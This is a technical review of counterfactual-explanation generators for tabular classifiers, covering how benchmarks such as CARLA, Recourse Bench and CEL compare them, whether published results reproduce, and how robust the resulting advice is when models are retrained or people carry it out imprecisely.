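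The CEM results on Adult are hard to interpret, and they don't give a fair idea of what an autoencoder can contribute. In 2021, adding the autoencoder raised redundancy from 3.96 to 9.68 and lowered yNN. In the rerun, CEM scored the same on every quality measure with and without the autoencoder, so the extra term may have had no effect.

### A high yNN doesn't mean that the counterfactual is realistic

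Pawelczyk and colleagues interpret the higher average yNN of dependence-based methods as a sign that these methods produce fewer outliers. On the Adult network, however, the gap is small, with an average of 0.48 for dependence-based methods and 0.42 for methods that ignore correlations. DiCE, which ignores correlations, scored 0.71 there, higher than all five dependence-based variants except CLUE.

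The CARLA paper also describes the ε-graph version of FACE as the strongest dependence-based method on yNN. Its scores are usually above 0.60, as reported, but it leads the dependence-based methods in only one of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, logistic regression on Adult. With the neural network on Adult, CLUE scored 0.17 higher. On Give Me Some Credit and COMPAS, both CLUE and the autoencoder version of CEM scored higher than FACE with either classifier.

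The near-perfect scores on Give Me Some Credit mean little because 93 per cent of the people belong to the wanted class. If the classifier approves about that share, five people picked at random would give a yNN of about 0.93, so REVISE's 1.00 is only slightly better than chance. On Adult, chance is about 0.24, so REVISE's 0.20 is no better than chance, while FACE's 0.60 to 0.65 is well above it. Low scores are more informative on Give Me Some Credit. Growing Spheres scored 0.40, far below chance, because it stops at the first approved point it finds, which tends to be close to people the classifier rejects.

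A more basic problem is that yNN doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are. Suppose all the bank's applicants lie exactly on the line where savings equal income. The counterfactual (3, 0) has a very high income but average savings, and nobody in the data is within two standard deviations of it. Its nearest neighbours are around (1.5, 1.5), where the bank approves everyone, so its yNN is 1. The plausible counterfactual just past (0.67, 0.67) has refused applicants on one side and approved applicants on the other, so its yNN is about 0.5. A generator can therefore raise its yNN by overshooting the boundary.

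Redelmeier and colleagues added a measure that does use distance, the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest records. It nearly reverses the ranking on the Adult network:

| Method | yNN (higher is better) | Average distance to five nearest records (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| DiCE | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| FACE, nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| REVISE | 0.59 | 0.12 |
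| Wachter's method | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.02 | 0.05 |

DiCE has a better yNN score than FACE, but its counterfactuals are nearly five times as far from real people as FACE's. C-CHVAE has the worst yNN score and the smallest distance from real people, which suggests that its counterfactuals are realistic but have neighbours that the network assigns to the unfavourable class.

The distance measure has its own bias because Redelmeier and colleagues searched the whole dataset for neighbours, including the people who needed advice. A counterfactual very close to the applicant's original record therefore has that record as a neighbour, which probably helps Wachter's method. FACE also benefits because it returns an existing record, so one of its five distances should be zero. Even without that record, its average would be only about 0.13.

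### Why FACE changed people's age and sex

On the Adult dataset, FACE changed about 1.4 immutable features per person, compared with 0.17 for DiCE. The other dependence-based methods changed about as many as FACE or more.

CLUE and REVISE change age because reconstruction error alters it along with the other features, and CARLA's versions had nothing to prevent this. The paper contradicts itself about REVISE, which can hold yes/no features fixed according to the overview but can't hold any feature fixed according to the text. C-CHVAE's original design avoids the problem, but CARLA's version evidently works differently. In CARLA's example run on the Adult dataset, C-CHVAE changed at least one immutable feature for each of the first five people.

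FACE can also keep features fixed, through its conditions function. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their version does this, though their overview limits it to yes/no features. That limit would explain why FACE changed age, but it should still have kept sex fixed, so the average on Adult should not have exceeded 1.

FACE's results look like those of a search with no constraints. On Give Me Some Credit, where age is the only immutable feature, FACE changed it for 98 or 99 per cent of people, which is about how often someone picked at random would have a different age.

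Redelmeier and colleagues corrected a mistake in CARLA's code for counting violations. They also noticed that the code didn't treat race as immutable on Adult, although the CARLA paper says it did. After the correction, Growing Spheres, CEM and AR-LIME had no violations on Adult, so their original figures there were probably wrong. FACE still had 1.40 and 1.44, now out of a possible 2, so the counting mistake doesn't explain its violations.

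FACE had suitable records to choose from. As a baseline, Redelmeier and colleagues searched the data for approved people with the same immutable features as the applicant. From these they chose the ones who differed in the fewest features, and then the closest of those. On Adult, this found a valid counterfactual for all 1,000 people with no violations. It changed 3.4 features on average, compared with 7.1 for FACE, and the changes added up to about a third as much. FACE's main purpose is to find a path from one person to the other, which the baseline doesn't do and CARLA doesn't measure. A bank should check whether the version of FACE it installs applies the constraints, since these results don't show that the method itself violates them.

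DiCE also changed immutable features, even though it too lets users hold features fixed. On the COMPAS network, it changed 1.03 per person, about as many as CLUE.

### When the success rate misleads

AR-LIME's low success rates are well established. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) describes another run of CARLA on Adult, in which AR-LIME succeeded for 29 per cent of people and Wachter's method for 50 per cent, almost the same rates as in 2021. Redelmeier and colleagues got 25 per cent for AR-LIME and 48 per cent for Wachter's method.

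The 25 per cent success rate overstates AR-LIME's performance because it covers only the 554 of 1,000 people for whom the method returned an answer. Only 139 people, or 14 per cent of the 1,000, received valid advice. If AR-LIME left a similar share of people without an answer in 2021, its 28 per cent success rate that year would mean that about 16 per cent of all applicants received valid advice.

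Failures also distort the other columns. yNN, for example, includes only valid counterfactuals, so AR-LIME's 0.89 on Give Me Some Credit is based on only the 7 per cent of its answers that were valid. Those may well be the answers for the people closest to approval.

AR's results on logistic regression are stranger, because its integer program is exact for linear classifiers. In the 2021 results, it succeeded for 52 per cent of people on Adult, 39 per cent on Give Me Some Credit and nobody on COMPAS. It also made 2.33 redundant changes per person on Give Me Some Credit, although the lowest-cost valid action can't include an unnecessary change that adds to the cost. The redundant changes probably came from the other actions that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried when the lowest-cost one failed. In the 2022 run, AR succeeded for everyone on Adult with no redundant changes, so the original failures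 seem to come from the set-up and not from integer programming.

Other methods did worse in the 2022 run. REVISE and C-CHVAE succeeded for nobody, although REVISE had succeeded for everyone on the Adult network. But Redelmeier and colleagues found that both methods succeeded for everyone. Researchers still use CARLA to run older methods for comparison, and in one test in *FCx* (2026), C-CHVAE produced valid counterfactuals for 48 per cent of people. Furman and colleagues point out that CARLA leaves much of the data preparation and constraint settings open. Ahmed and colleagues add that it has no systematic check of its versions of the methods against the original papers' results.

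The 2022 run also included GeCo, a heuristic search that was not in the original comparison. On the Adult dataset, GeCo found a counterfactual for every person tested, made no redundant changes and violated no constraints, with both kinds of classifier. No method in the 2021 results achieved all three.

### One man's counterfactuals

Some of the counterfactuals are odd in ways the averages don't show. Redelmeier and colleagues printed the counterfactuals for the first person in their Adult test, a 39-year-old man who worked 40 hours a week and had capital gains of $2,174. CEM raised his capital gains to $5,945. CRUDS nearly doubled his age and his years of education. Growing Spheres gave him negative capital losses and lowered his census weight, the number of people his record represents in the survey, from 77,516 to 4,055. He can't control the weight, but it wasn't on the list of immutable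 features, so CARLA didn't count the change as a violation.

DiCE changed only his working hours, from 40 to 97 a week. This is impractical advice, but it scores very well on CARLA's measures because it changes only one feature, makes no redundant changes and leaves immutable features alone.

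## What later benchmarks add, and whether published results can be reproduced

CARLA's results depend on its code, its data preparation and the 100 people it tested, so they are worth checking against other benchmarks. Three larger comparisons cover many of the same generators. One appeared a month before CARLA, and the other two, Recourse Bench and CEL, are from 2026.

### Ten algorithms on 22 datasets

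Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, ran ten algorithms on 3,925 records from 22 datasets, with a small neural network for each dataset. CADEX, a gradient method, changed the decision most often, for 90 per cent of records. Growing Spheres produced the counterfactuals closest to the original records, with an average straight-line distance of 0.75. CADEX ranked second on distance, with an average of 4.3.

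The researchers then counted only realistic counterfactuals, meaning those whose numerical values stayed within the range in the data and whose groups of one-hot columns each contained a single 1. CADEX's share fell to 66 per cent, and no other algorithm's exceeded 33. This restriction removed 77 per cent of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals and 48 per cent of DiCE's. Much of Growing Spheres' lead on data with categories therefore came from impossible points.

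Mazzine and Martens also ran each algorithm twice on the same records. Six of the ten always returned the same counterfactual both times. ALIBIC, another gradient method, repeated its result for only 24 per cent of records on datasets that mix numbers and categories, so a refused applicant who asked twice would usually get different advice.

### How Recourse Bench checks a generator against its paper

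Ahmed and colleagues sort their 27 generators into six families by search method: solvers and logic, gradients, latent codes, simple local approximations of the classifier, gradient-free heuristics, and searches among existing records. The collection still lacks causality-based methods.

Before comparing the generators with one another, the researchers compared each with its original paper. They first classified each generator by whether they had the original code and data.

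| Category | Code | Data | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Original | Original | 18 |
| Replicable | Original | Different | 0 |
| Robust | New | Original | 2 |
| Generalizable | New | Different | 7 |

These labels describe the available materials, not the outcome. C-CHVAE counts as "reproducible", although its log contains no comparison with a published number.

Next, the researchers listed each paper's main claims and marked them verified, partially verified or unverified. They left mathematical proofs aside. Where a paper gave a comparable number, they checked whether theirs was within 15 per cent of it and calculated a corrected coefficient of variation:

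CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) · s* / |m|.

Here n is the number of values, m is their mean and s* is their sample standard deviation. The factor in brackets compensates for small samples, which tend to understate variation. For example, the published sparsity figure for APAS, a generator designed to withstand changes to the classifier, is 0.093, and the rerun gave 0.068. The mean is 0.0805 and the standard deviation is 0.0177, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.220. With two values the factor is 1.125, so CV* is 0.247. The rerun's figure is also 27 per cent below the published one, so it fails the 15 per cent test.

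CV* is hard to interpret when the values being compared are near zero. With one published value and one rerun value, CV* is 1.591 whenever exactly one of them is zero, whether the other is 0.001 or 1,000. Five generators have a maximum CV* of 1.591, which may reflect trivial differences between the published and rerun values.

Fifteen of the 27 logs record how many figures passed the 15 per cent test. Across those 15, 517 of 725 figures passed, or 71 per cent. All 32 figures for CFVAE, a VAE-based generator, passed, but only 57 of 132 did for DiverseDist, which searches existing records for varied counterfactuals.

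### What the checks confirmed for six well-known generators

The older generators that researchers most often use as baselines had some of the weakest checks.

| Generator | What the rerun showed | What it left unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | Two versions crossed the threshold in a small test, and MAD weighting cut the change in a costly feature from 0.238 to 0.003 | The law-school and diabetes results |
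| DiCE | On COMPAS, its sets were more varied than those from random restarts, and 96.5 to 100 per cent valid | The paper's figures |
| FACE | It found paths through simulated data | Any result on real data |
| C-CHVAE | The code ran and recorded validity, outliers and connectedness | Its published lead on outliers and connectedness |
| REVISE | In a simulated test, its answer lay exactly on the surface containing the data, while a direct search missed by 0.344 | The paper's tables |
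| Growing Spheres | One of four figures passed | The sparsity results |

Growing Spheres is the only generator with a count of how many rerun figures match its paper. The only clear match was the AUC, which measures how well the classifier predicts. The maximum number of features that Growing Spheres changed in the rerun differed from the published maximum by 68.5 per cent. The highest CV* in the log, 0.829, is consistent with that difference only if the rerun's maximum was lower.

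The small tests show that an algorithm can do what its designers intended, but they are weak evidence of how well it does on real data. REVISE got a perfect result, for instance, but so should any generator whose decoder can only produce points on the right surface. Ahmed and colleagues marked the main claims for all six generators "partially verified", a label that also covers PROBE, for which 26 of 36 figures passed.

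### Recourse Bench's main results

In their benchmark, Ahmed and colleagues explained up to 50 unfavourable decisions for each combination of dataset and classifier, mostly using the settings from the original papers. Their yNN is the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training records, so lower is better, unlike CARLA's measure of the same name. The table gives results for neural networks, first on Adult and then on the credit data.

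| Method | Valid | Columns changed | Distance from the original | Distance to five nearest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 44% / 70% | 3.8 / 7.9 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.21 |
| DiCE | 100% / 100% | 10.0 / 7.8 | 2.16 / 1.08 | 1.42 / 0.32 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% / 100% | 16.9 / 4.2 | 4.04 / 1.80 | 3.48 / 1.23 |
| FACE | No result / 90% | No result / 6.4 | No result / 0.47 | No result / 0.15 |
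| C-CHVAE | 100% / 100% | 6.5 / 11.9 | 1.96 / 2.11 | 1.82 / 0.90 |
| REVISE | 36% / 58% | 5.2 / 9.0 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.24 |

The researchers conclude that no method is best overall. CoGS, a generator designed for sparse counterfactuals, did very well on validity and the number of columns changed. With neural networks, at least 98 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid on all four datasets, and it changed between 1.0 and 1.3 columns on average. But CoGS ran so slowly that its reproducibility check covered very few people.

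Changing the classifier from a linear model to a neural network often lowered validity. For Wachter's method, validity fell from 100 to 74 per cent on COMPAS and from 68 to 44 per cent on Adult. For LARR, which builds a linear approximation of the classifier, it fell from 100 per cent to zero on COMPAS.

Ahmed and colleagues give CFVAE as another example because its validity on COMPAS fell from 100 to 38 per cent. But when they repeated the COMPAS test with four random samples of people, CFVAE's validity averaged 77 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. DiCE's average distance with the linear model was 0.35 in the main results and 1.25 in the repeat, where the standard deviation was 0.08. They call the variation minor, which is true among the four samples. But both repeat results differ from the main ones by more than ten standard deviations, so something other than the choice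 of people must have changed.

Unlike CARLA, Recourse Bench doesn't report how often a method changes immutable features. PROBE, ROAR and two other methods changed all 51 columns of the Adult data for the linear model. The benchmark treats age and sex as immutable in this dataset, so these methods apparently didn't enforce the restriction.

A separate test measured the variety within a set of counterfactuals, which CARLA couldn't assess. On German credit data, each method produced up to five counterfactuals per person. All of DiCE's were valid and distinct. EMC-COLS is a heuristic search for use when a person's costs are unknown. With the linear model, its sets were more varied than DiCE's (an average distance of 0.87 between counterfactuals, against 0.79) and closer to the person (0.81 against 1.02). With the network, DiCE's sets were more varied but still farther from the person.

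### CEL scores plausibility with PPCEF's kind of model

CEL covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, five of which have a numerical outcome instead of classes. Furman and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn while training on the rest. Unlike a single split, this shows how much results vary with the data. But their main classification results are averages over logistic regression and a neural network, so they can't show the kind of drop that Recourse Bench found for Wachter's method.

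The paper presents most results as box plots and describes them in words:

| Method | Validity | Distance | Sparsity | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Not among the methods with reported problems | Not ranked | Changed the fewest features | Moderate |
| C-CHVAE | Near-perfect | Third closest | Not ranked | High |
| PPCEF | Near-perfect | Second closest | Not ranked | High |

CADEX was closest. Wachter's method isn't in the classification plots, although the conclusion describes its counterfactuals as close but possibly in low-density regions. It is in the results for numerical outcomes, where the goal was to raise the prediction by 20 per cent of its range. Its average log density there was 8.50, but it missed the target by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half the requested increase. A counterfactual that moves too little can easily stay among real records, where density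 is high.

The density score comes from a normalizing flow like the one in PPCEF, which shares two authors with CEL. The library's example code passes the same trained flow to PPCEF and the scoring function. It only requires PPCEF's counterfactuals to have a higher density than the lowest quarter of test records, whereas the original paper used the median. C-CHVAE does not use the flow, so its high score is better evidence of plausibility than PPCEF's.

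The library's documentation is less reliable than the benchmark. CEL's *Counterfactual Methods* rates plausibility as low for Wachter's method, medium for DiCE and high for C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which fits the paper. But it lists C-CHVAE as slow, although C-CHVAE was the fastest method in the classification results.

### Which rankings persist

Wachter's method consistently produces close counterfactuals. In Recourse Bench, it had the shortest average distance of the six well-known generators on every dataset, with both linear models and networks. It also had the shortest average distance on every dataset in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). However, it often fails with networks across benchmarks. On Adult, it succeeded for 50 per cent of people in CARLA and 44 per cent in Recourse Bench.

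Other rankings reverse, including that of Growing Spheres, which had the shortest distances in 2021 but the longest of any method on Adult in Recourse Bench. There it changed 16.9 columns by a total distance of 4.04, close to the 4.11 that 16.9 complete switches between 0 and 1 would give. Recourse Bench's version therefore seems to replace whole categories, whereas the version that Mazzine and Martens ran could change a column by a fraction.

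DiCE made the fewest changes in CEL and nearly the fewest in CARLA, but on Adult in Recourse Bench it changed ten columns, twice as many as REVISE. Part of the difference is because CARLA reduced every categorical feature to two values, while Recourse Bench kept all the values and counts a switch between them as two changed columns. This difference in counting can't explain why the order of DiCE and REVISE reversed, so the code or settings probably differ too.

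C-CHVAE's counterfactuals score high on density in CEL, but in Recourse Bench they are over four times as far from their nearest records as those from Wachter's method, on both Adult and the credit data. CEL's density score measures how typical a point is of people who receive the wanted decision, whereas Recourse Bench's distance, like the one Redelmeier and colleagues used, favours counterfactuals that differ little from the original record. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because C-CHVAE had the best distance score when Redelmeier and colleagues reran the comparison on Adult.

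### Different data and algorithms under the same names

Some benchmarks that seem to share a dataset differ in what they predict or which records they use. On COMPAS, CARLA's network predicts whether someone was rated high risk, with 85 per cent accuracy, while Recourse Bench's network predicts whether the person reoffended, with 69 per cent accuracy. CARLA uses 150,000 records from Give Me Some Credit, 93 per cent of them in the wanted class, while CEL uses 16,714, split evenly between the classes. Recourse Bench also cites Give Me Some Credit as the source of its credit data, but it lists sex among the features. Give Me Some Credit doesn't record sex, so the data probably come from somewhere else.

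Algorithm names can be just as misleading, because studies use the same name for different methods. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), "FACE" returns the nearest training record in the wanted class, without using a graph, path or density estimate. *FCx* tests a version of DiCE that samples at random, and only 55 per cent of that version's counterfactuals were valid on one dataset. DiCE scored 100 per cent throughout Recourse Bench, but with a different search, so the two results don't conflict. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi let Wachter's method change only numerical features, which puts it at a disadvantage wherever a decision depends on categorical ones.

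### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

All generators in a comparison should explain the same trained classifier to the same people, with the same encoding, scaling and immutable features. Researchers should tune each one with equal effort. Default or published settings are easy to defend, but they favour methods whose designers used similar data.

A generator can have a lower average distance simply because it fails on the hard cases. Suppose one loan applicant needs to raise income by 1 and another, already at (0.9, 0), needs only 0.1. A generator that succeeds only for the second has an average distance of 0.1. One that finds the best answer for both averages 0.55, which looks more than five times worse, although it did equally well for the second applicant. Mazzine and Martens avoided this by ranking failures last, but then a generator can rank first on distance because it fails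 less often, even if its counterfactuals are farther away. CADEX came first on distance among realistic counterfactuals with an average of 4.54, while the runner-up averaged 1.5 but failed more often. It's better to compare distances only for people for whom both generators succeeded, and to report validity as well.

The plausibility score should come from a model that none of the generators optimises, and a second measure of a different kind would help show whether the ranking depends on that score. The number of people also matters, because with 50 people a validity of 44 per cent could easily be off by 14 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of Wachter's method and REVISE on Adult.

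## When the advice fails after it is given: retrained models, imprecise changes and real users

The benchmarks test each counterfactual immediately, on the classifier it was made for. But a loan applicant who first has to find a better-paid job may not return to the bank for a year. By then, the bank may have retrained its classifier, and the applicant's changes may only roughly match the advice.

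### A small move of the boundary

Suppose retraining moves the loan boundary from 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 to 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.2. The bank now refuses an applicant who raised income by one standard deviation to reach (1, 0), because the sum there is 2. It also refuses an applicant at (1.1, 0), which lies on the new line. An applicant at (0.8, 0.8) has a sum of 2.4 and gets the loan, but after a total change of 1.6 instead of 1.

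This can happen without new data, because two training runs on the same records can produce equally accurate classifiers that disagree about individual people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, and they call the set of all nearly optimal models the *Rashomon set*.

### ROAR plans for the worst change

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which looks for the counterfactual that holds up best against the most damaging plausible change to the classifier:

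minimise over x′ the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ c(x, x′).

Here w is the classifier's weights, δ is a change to them, and Δ is the set of plausible changes, such as those that move each weight by at most a fixed amount. The loss ℓ penalises scores far from approval. The search alternates between finding the δ that most increases the loss for the current x′ and updating x′ with a gradient step computed on the altered classifier.

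If each of the three numbers in the loan formula can change by up to 0.1, the worst case is σ(1.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 2.1). An applicant who changes only income then needs a rise of 1.11, to about £46,600. The point (0.8, 0.8) still passes.

Like AR-LIME, ROAR handles non-linear classifiers with a local linear approximation, which can be wrong at the decision boundary. Kostrzewa and colleagues cite recent comparisons in which ROAR's advice often failed after the classifier was retrained.

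### ElliCE uses the shape of the Rashomon set

ROAR's Δ treats all weights alike, but the data determine some combinations of weights much more precisely than others. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the trained weights w. It is long in directions where the weights can change with little loss of accuracy and short elsewhere. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives x′ has an exact formula, so the generator can require

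w·x′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t.

The first term is the current classifier's score before the sigmoid, and t is the target. ε is the extra training loss a model may have and still count as nearly optimal. The matrix H measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights change.

In the loan data, income and savings nearly always rise together, so the records give little information about how much each contributes to the decision. If all records count equally and the constant in the formula is fixed, the square root is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance that DACE uses. That distance is 0.67 at (0.67, 0.67) and 3.48 at (1, 0). If the penalty is a tenth of the distance, an applicant who changes only income needs a rise of 1.21 instead of 1, which is 21 per cent more effort. An applicant who raises both features together needs 0.69 of each instead of 0.67, which is 3 per cent more.

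Turbal and colleagues tested counterfactuals on groups of alternative neural networks and counted a counterfactual as robust only if every network in the group assigned it the desired class. The table gives the results on diabetes data. T:Rex looks for points where the score is high and varies little nearby, and PROPLACE restricts the search to plausible points.

| Method | Robust to retraining | Robust to random noise in the weights | Robust to adversarial changes in the weights | Distance from the original |
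|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 99% | 98% | 2.15 to 3.22 |
| T:Rex | 94% | 90% | 94% | 2.47 to 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 40% | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 19% | 8% | 2.01 |

ElliCE's advice required up to 73 per cent more change than ROAR's. For neural networks, ElliCE's guarantee covers only changes to the last layer, but retraining changes every layer. The 98 per cent in the first column is therefore an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

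### Learning where retrained models agree

CROCE, a generator by Kostrzewa and colleagues, directly measures agreement among retrained classifiers. It first trains 40 classifiers on random resamples of the data and averages their approval probabilities for each person to get a score, s. It then trains a normalizing flow to model which records are typical at each level of s. To advise someone, it looks for the smallest change that reaches a typical record with s at or above a chosen level γ. The bank can change γ without retraining the flow.

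On the HELOC credit data, Kostrzewa and colleagues retrained the classifier 30 times on records the generators had not seen. With a neural network and γ at 0.7, an average of 93 per cent of the retrained classifiers approved CROCE's counterfactuals. Raising γ to 0.9 increased this to 98 per cent, but also increased the summed change from 2.2 to 3.2.

The paper describes γ as the minimum share of models that agree, but s is an average probability. If half the models give a score of 1 and half give 0.4, s is 0.7 even though half the models predict refusal. Even if retraining never altered the loan classifier, γ = 0.7 would still require an income of about £51,400 instead of £45,000.

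### Whether dense regions make advice robust

Many researchers expect advice to last longer if it leads to a region with plenty of data. Training penalises mistakes on real records, so accurate classifiers have to agree where there are many records, but their boundaries can differ where there are few. The ElliCE calculation for the loan applicant supports this.

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DensityFlow, a generator based on this argument. One network moves a person's record along a continuous path towards approval. A second network learns to distinguish approved records, refused records and random noise spread evenly over the space. Its output for "approved" minus its output for "noise" estimates the log density of approved records, up to a constant. Training penalises paths that end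 where this estimate is low.

Tan and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on seven kinds of classifier, including nearest neighbours, boosted trees and neural networks. On Adult, DensityFlow's counterfactuals were valid for 90 per cent of classifiers on average, compared with 75 per cent for the best competitor. On HELOC, the competitor BetaRCE did slightly better, with 77 per cent against DensityFlow's 76. Removing the density term lowered validity on all four real datasets, including a fall from 66 to 50 per cent on a small medical one, but on Adult and HELOC the drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

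Density alone isn't enough. The HELOC results of Kostrzewa and colleagues include PPCEF, which requires a high density but only a small margin past the boundary:

| Generator and classifier | Retrained classifiers that approve | Summed change | Distance to ten nearest records in the wanted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF, neural network | 65% | 1.79 | 0.46 |
| PPCEF, logistic regression | 42% | 1.80 | 0.49 |
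| CROCE (γ = 0.7), neural network | 93% | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| CROCE (γ = 0.7), logistic regression | 99.9% | 3.38 | 0.59 |

With logistic regression, PPCEF's counterfactuals were closer to real records than those of any other method tested, but they were invalid under most retrained classifiers. The loan example shows why. When the boundary moves to 2.2, the bank refuses the plausible point (0.67, 0.67) but approves (1.2, 0), where there are hardly any applicants. For normally distributed data, the ROAR paper also proves a lower bound on the probability that some model changes will invalidate counterfactuals, even those drawn from the data distribution.

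Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, identify a better predictor: dominance, the extent to which good outcomes outnumber bad ones nearby. They prove that a point's chance of approval by a random model from the Rashomon set rises with dominance, if the models are flexible enough to fit any set of labels. They estimated dominance as the density of good outcomes minus the density of bad ones, and on most of the 36 datasets they tested, it correlated with validity after retraining. A crowded region where half the borrowers default therefore offers little protection against retraining.

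### Sharing the burden with the lender

Regions where good outcomes dominate mostly reflect the majority group. Ganesh and colleagues found that making advice more robust usually widened the gap between demographic groups in how much change the advice required. On some datasets, the gap kept growing after validity had stopped improving.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) presents a generator for cases with several competing models, which can be of different kinds, such as trees and networks. It looks for the change within a person's budget that makes the lowest score from any of the models as high as possible. Jabbari points out that sometimes no change within the budget can satisfy every model, because the models' approval regions may not overlap at all or may overlap only beyond the budget.

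Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders take on part of the work. When a bank updates its classifier, it could train k equally good models and deploy one that honours the advice it has given. If a random model approves a person's counterfactual with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent models does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.42, the figure for PPCEF with logistic regression, five models raise the chance of approval to 93 per cent. The paper's statement that people with medium values of p gain most holds only for small k. With 100 models, the people who gain most have a p of about 4.5 per cent, and their chance rises to 99 per cent. The bank would then be choosing the rare model that approves someone whom nearly all equally good models refuse. Ganesh and colleagues warn that lending to people who are very unlikely to repay can be predatory.

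The formula also covers only one person at a time, while a bank has to use the same model for everyone. The researchers therefore picked the model for which the most advice still worked in their experiments. Choosing among 10 models improved validity, and choosing among 100 improved it further, mainly where it had been moderate. Some people's advice still failed, and the bank's choice doesn't help an applicant who goes to a different lender.

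### When people carry out the advice imprecisely

An applicant told to earn £46,500 may end up with £45,500 and slightly lower savings. PROBE, from *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022), allows for this by limiting the *invalidation rate*, the probability that a counterfactual stops working when random noise is added to it. For the loan classifier, if the noise in each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the rate is

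Φ(−(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) / (σ√5)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and √5 is the length of the weight vector (2, 1).

When σ is 0.1, equivalent to £1,500 of income, the failure rate is 50 per cent on the boundary, 19 per cent at (1.1, 0) and 4 per cent at (1.2, 0). An applicant who changes only income would need an income of about £47,100 to keep the risk to 10 per cent, £47,800 for 5 per cent and £48,900 for 1 per cent.

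In the paper's experiments, PROBE's advice required smaller changes than advice from other robust methods, such as ROAR, and failed less often than advice from methods that ignore noise. The measured failure rates matched the rates users had requested. But random noise is an optimistic model of human error, because it makes people overshoot as often as they fall short. Someone who gives up halfway falls much further short than PROBE allows for.

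### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also change the classifier. If thousands of applicants raise their savings by borrowing from relatives, high savings no longer predict repayment, and the retrained classifier may refuse the people who followed the advice. The small changes in weights that ROAR allows for wouldn't cover this.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice *performatively valid* if it still works on the best classifier trained on data that include the people who followed it. They prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail this test only if it changes an effect of the real outcome, such as a programmer's GitHub activity, or if the decision or advice depends on such an effect.

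For the second reason, even advice to gain real qualifications can fail. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company interviews everyone with a degree, because 55 per cent of them are qualified. Among people without a degree, GitHub activity shows exactly who is qualified, so the company rejects only those who have neither, and advises them to get a degree. But their lack of activity reveals low autonomy, which a degree doesn't change, and only 18 per cent of them become qualified. If they make up a fifth of the next training data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls to 43 per cent. The new model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed the advice.

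In the experiments, advice that aimed to improve the real outcome didn't fail in this way. On college admissions data, acceptance after retraining fell by nearly 80 per cent for people who followed ordinary counterfactuals or acceptance-focused causal recourse. For people who followed improvement-focused recourse, it stayed the same, both on this data and in five simulated settings. The researchers had made the outcome's consequences easier to change than its causes, which ensured that the first two methods would target the consequences. The 80 per cent fall therefore shows how bad the effect can be but doesn't indicate its usual size.

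### Whether counterfactuals help the people who receive them

Two of ROAR's designers later questioned whether counterfactuals are the right form of advice. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) starts from hidden assumptions that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan had identified. Counterfactuals often assume that features change independently and that the data reveal how hard each change is. They also assume that the classifier stays the same, makes a yes/no decision and is monotonic, so that someone told to earn £45,000 is still approved at £60,000. A generator also doesn't account for circumstances outside the data, such as childcare that prevents someone from working more shifts.

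Upadhyay and colleagues tested the effect of such unknown circumstances. Crowd workers played career counsellors for students whom an employer had refused an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression made the decision. The participants chose up to four courses, each adding one star, so that the student could reapply successfully as soon as possible. They saw either a counterfactual or *reason codes*, a ranked list of the three most important skills. The algorithm had no information about the course timetable. In the "aligned" tasks, students could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the "misaligned" tasks, those courses took three semesters, although another successful combination took two.

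| Explanation | Successful reapplications | Average semesters, aligned | Average semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1 (100 people)* | | | |
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| *Experiment 3 (102 people)* | | | |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, a counterfactual didn't significantly raise the success rate, although following it exactly would always have worked. When the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, about 90 per cent of successful plans took three semesters, compared with about half among participants given reason codes. Most participants given the counterfactual followed it, while those given reason codes more often considered the timetable. Even so, 74 per cent preferred the counterfactual, often because it was more specific.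 A second experiment replaced the counterfactual with bars showing how much each skill mattered, and these did no better than reason codes.

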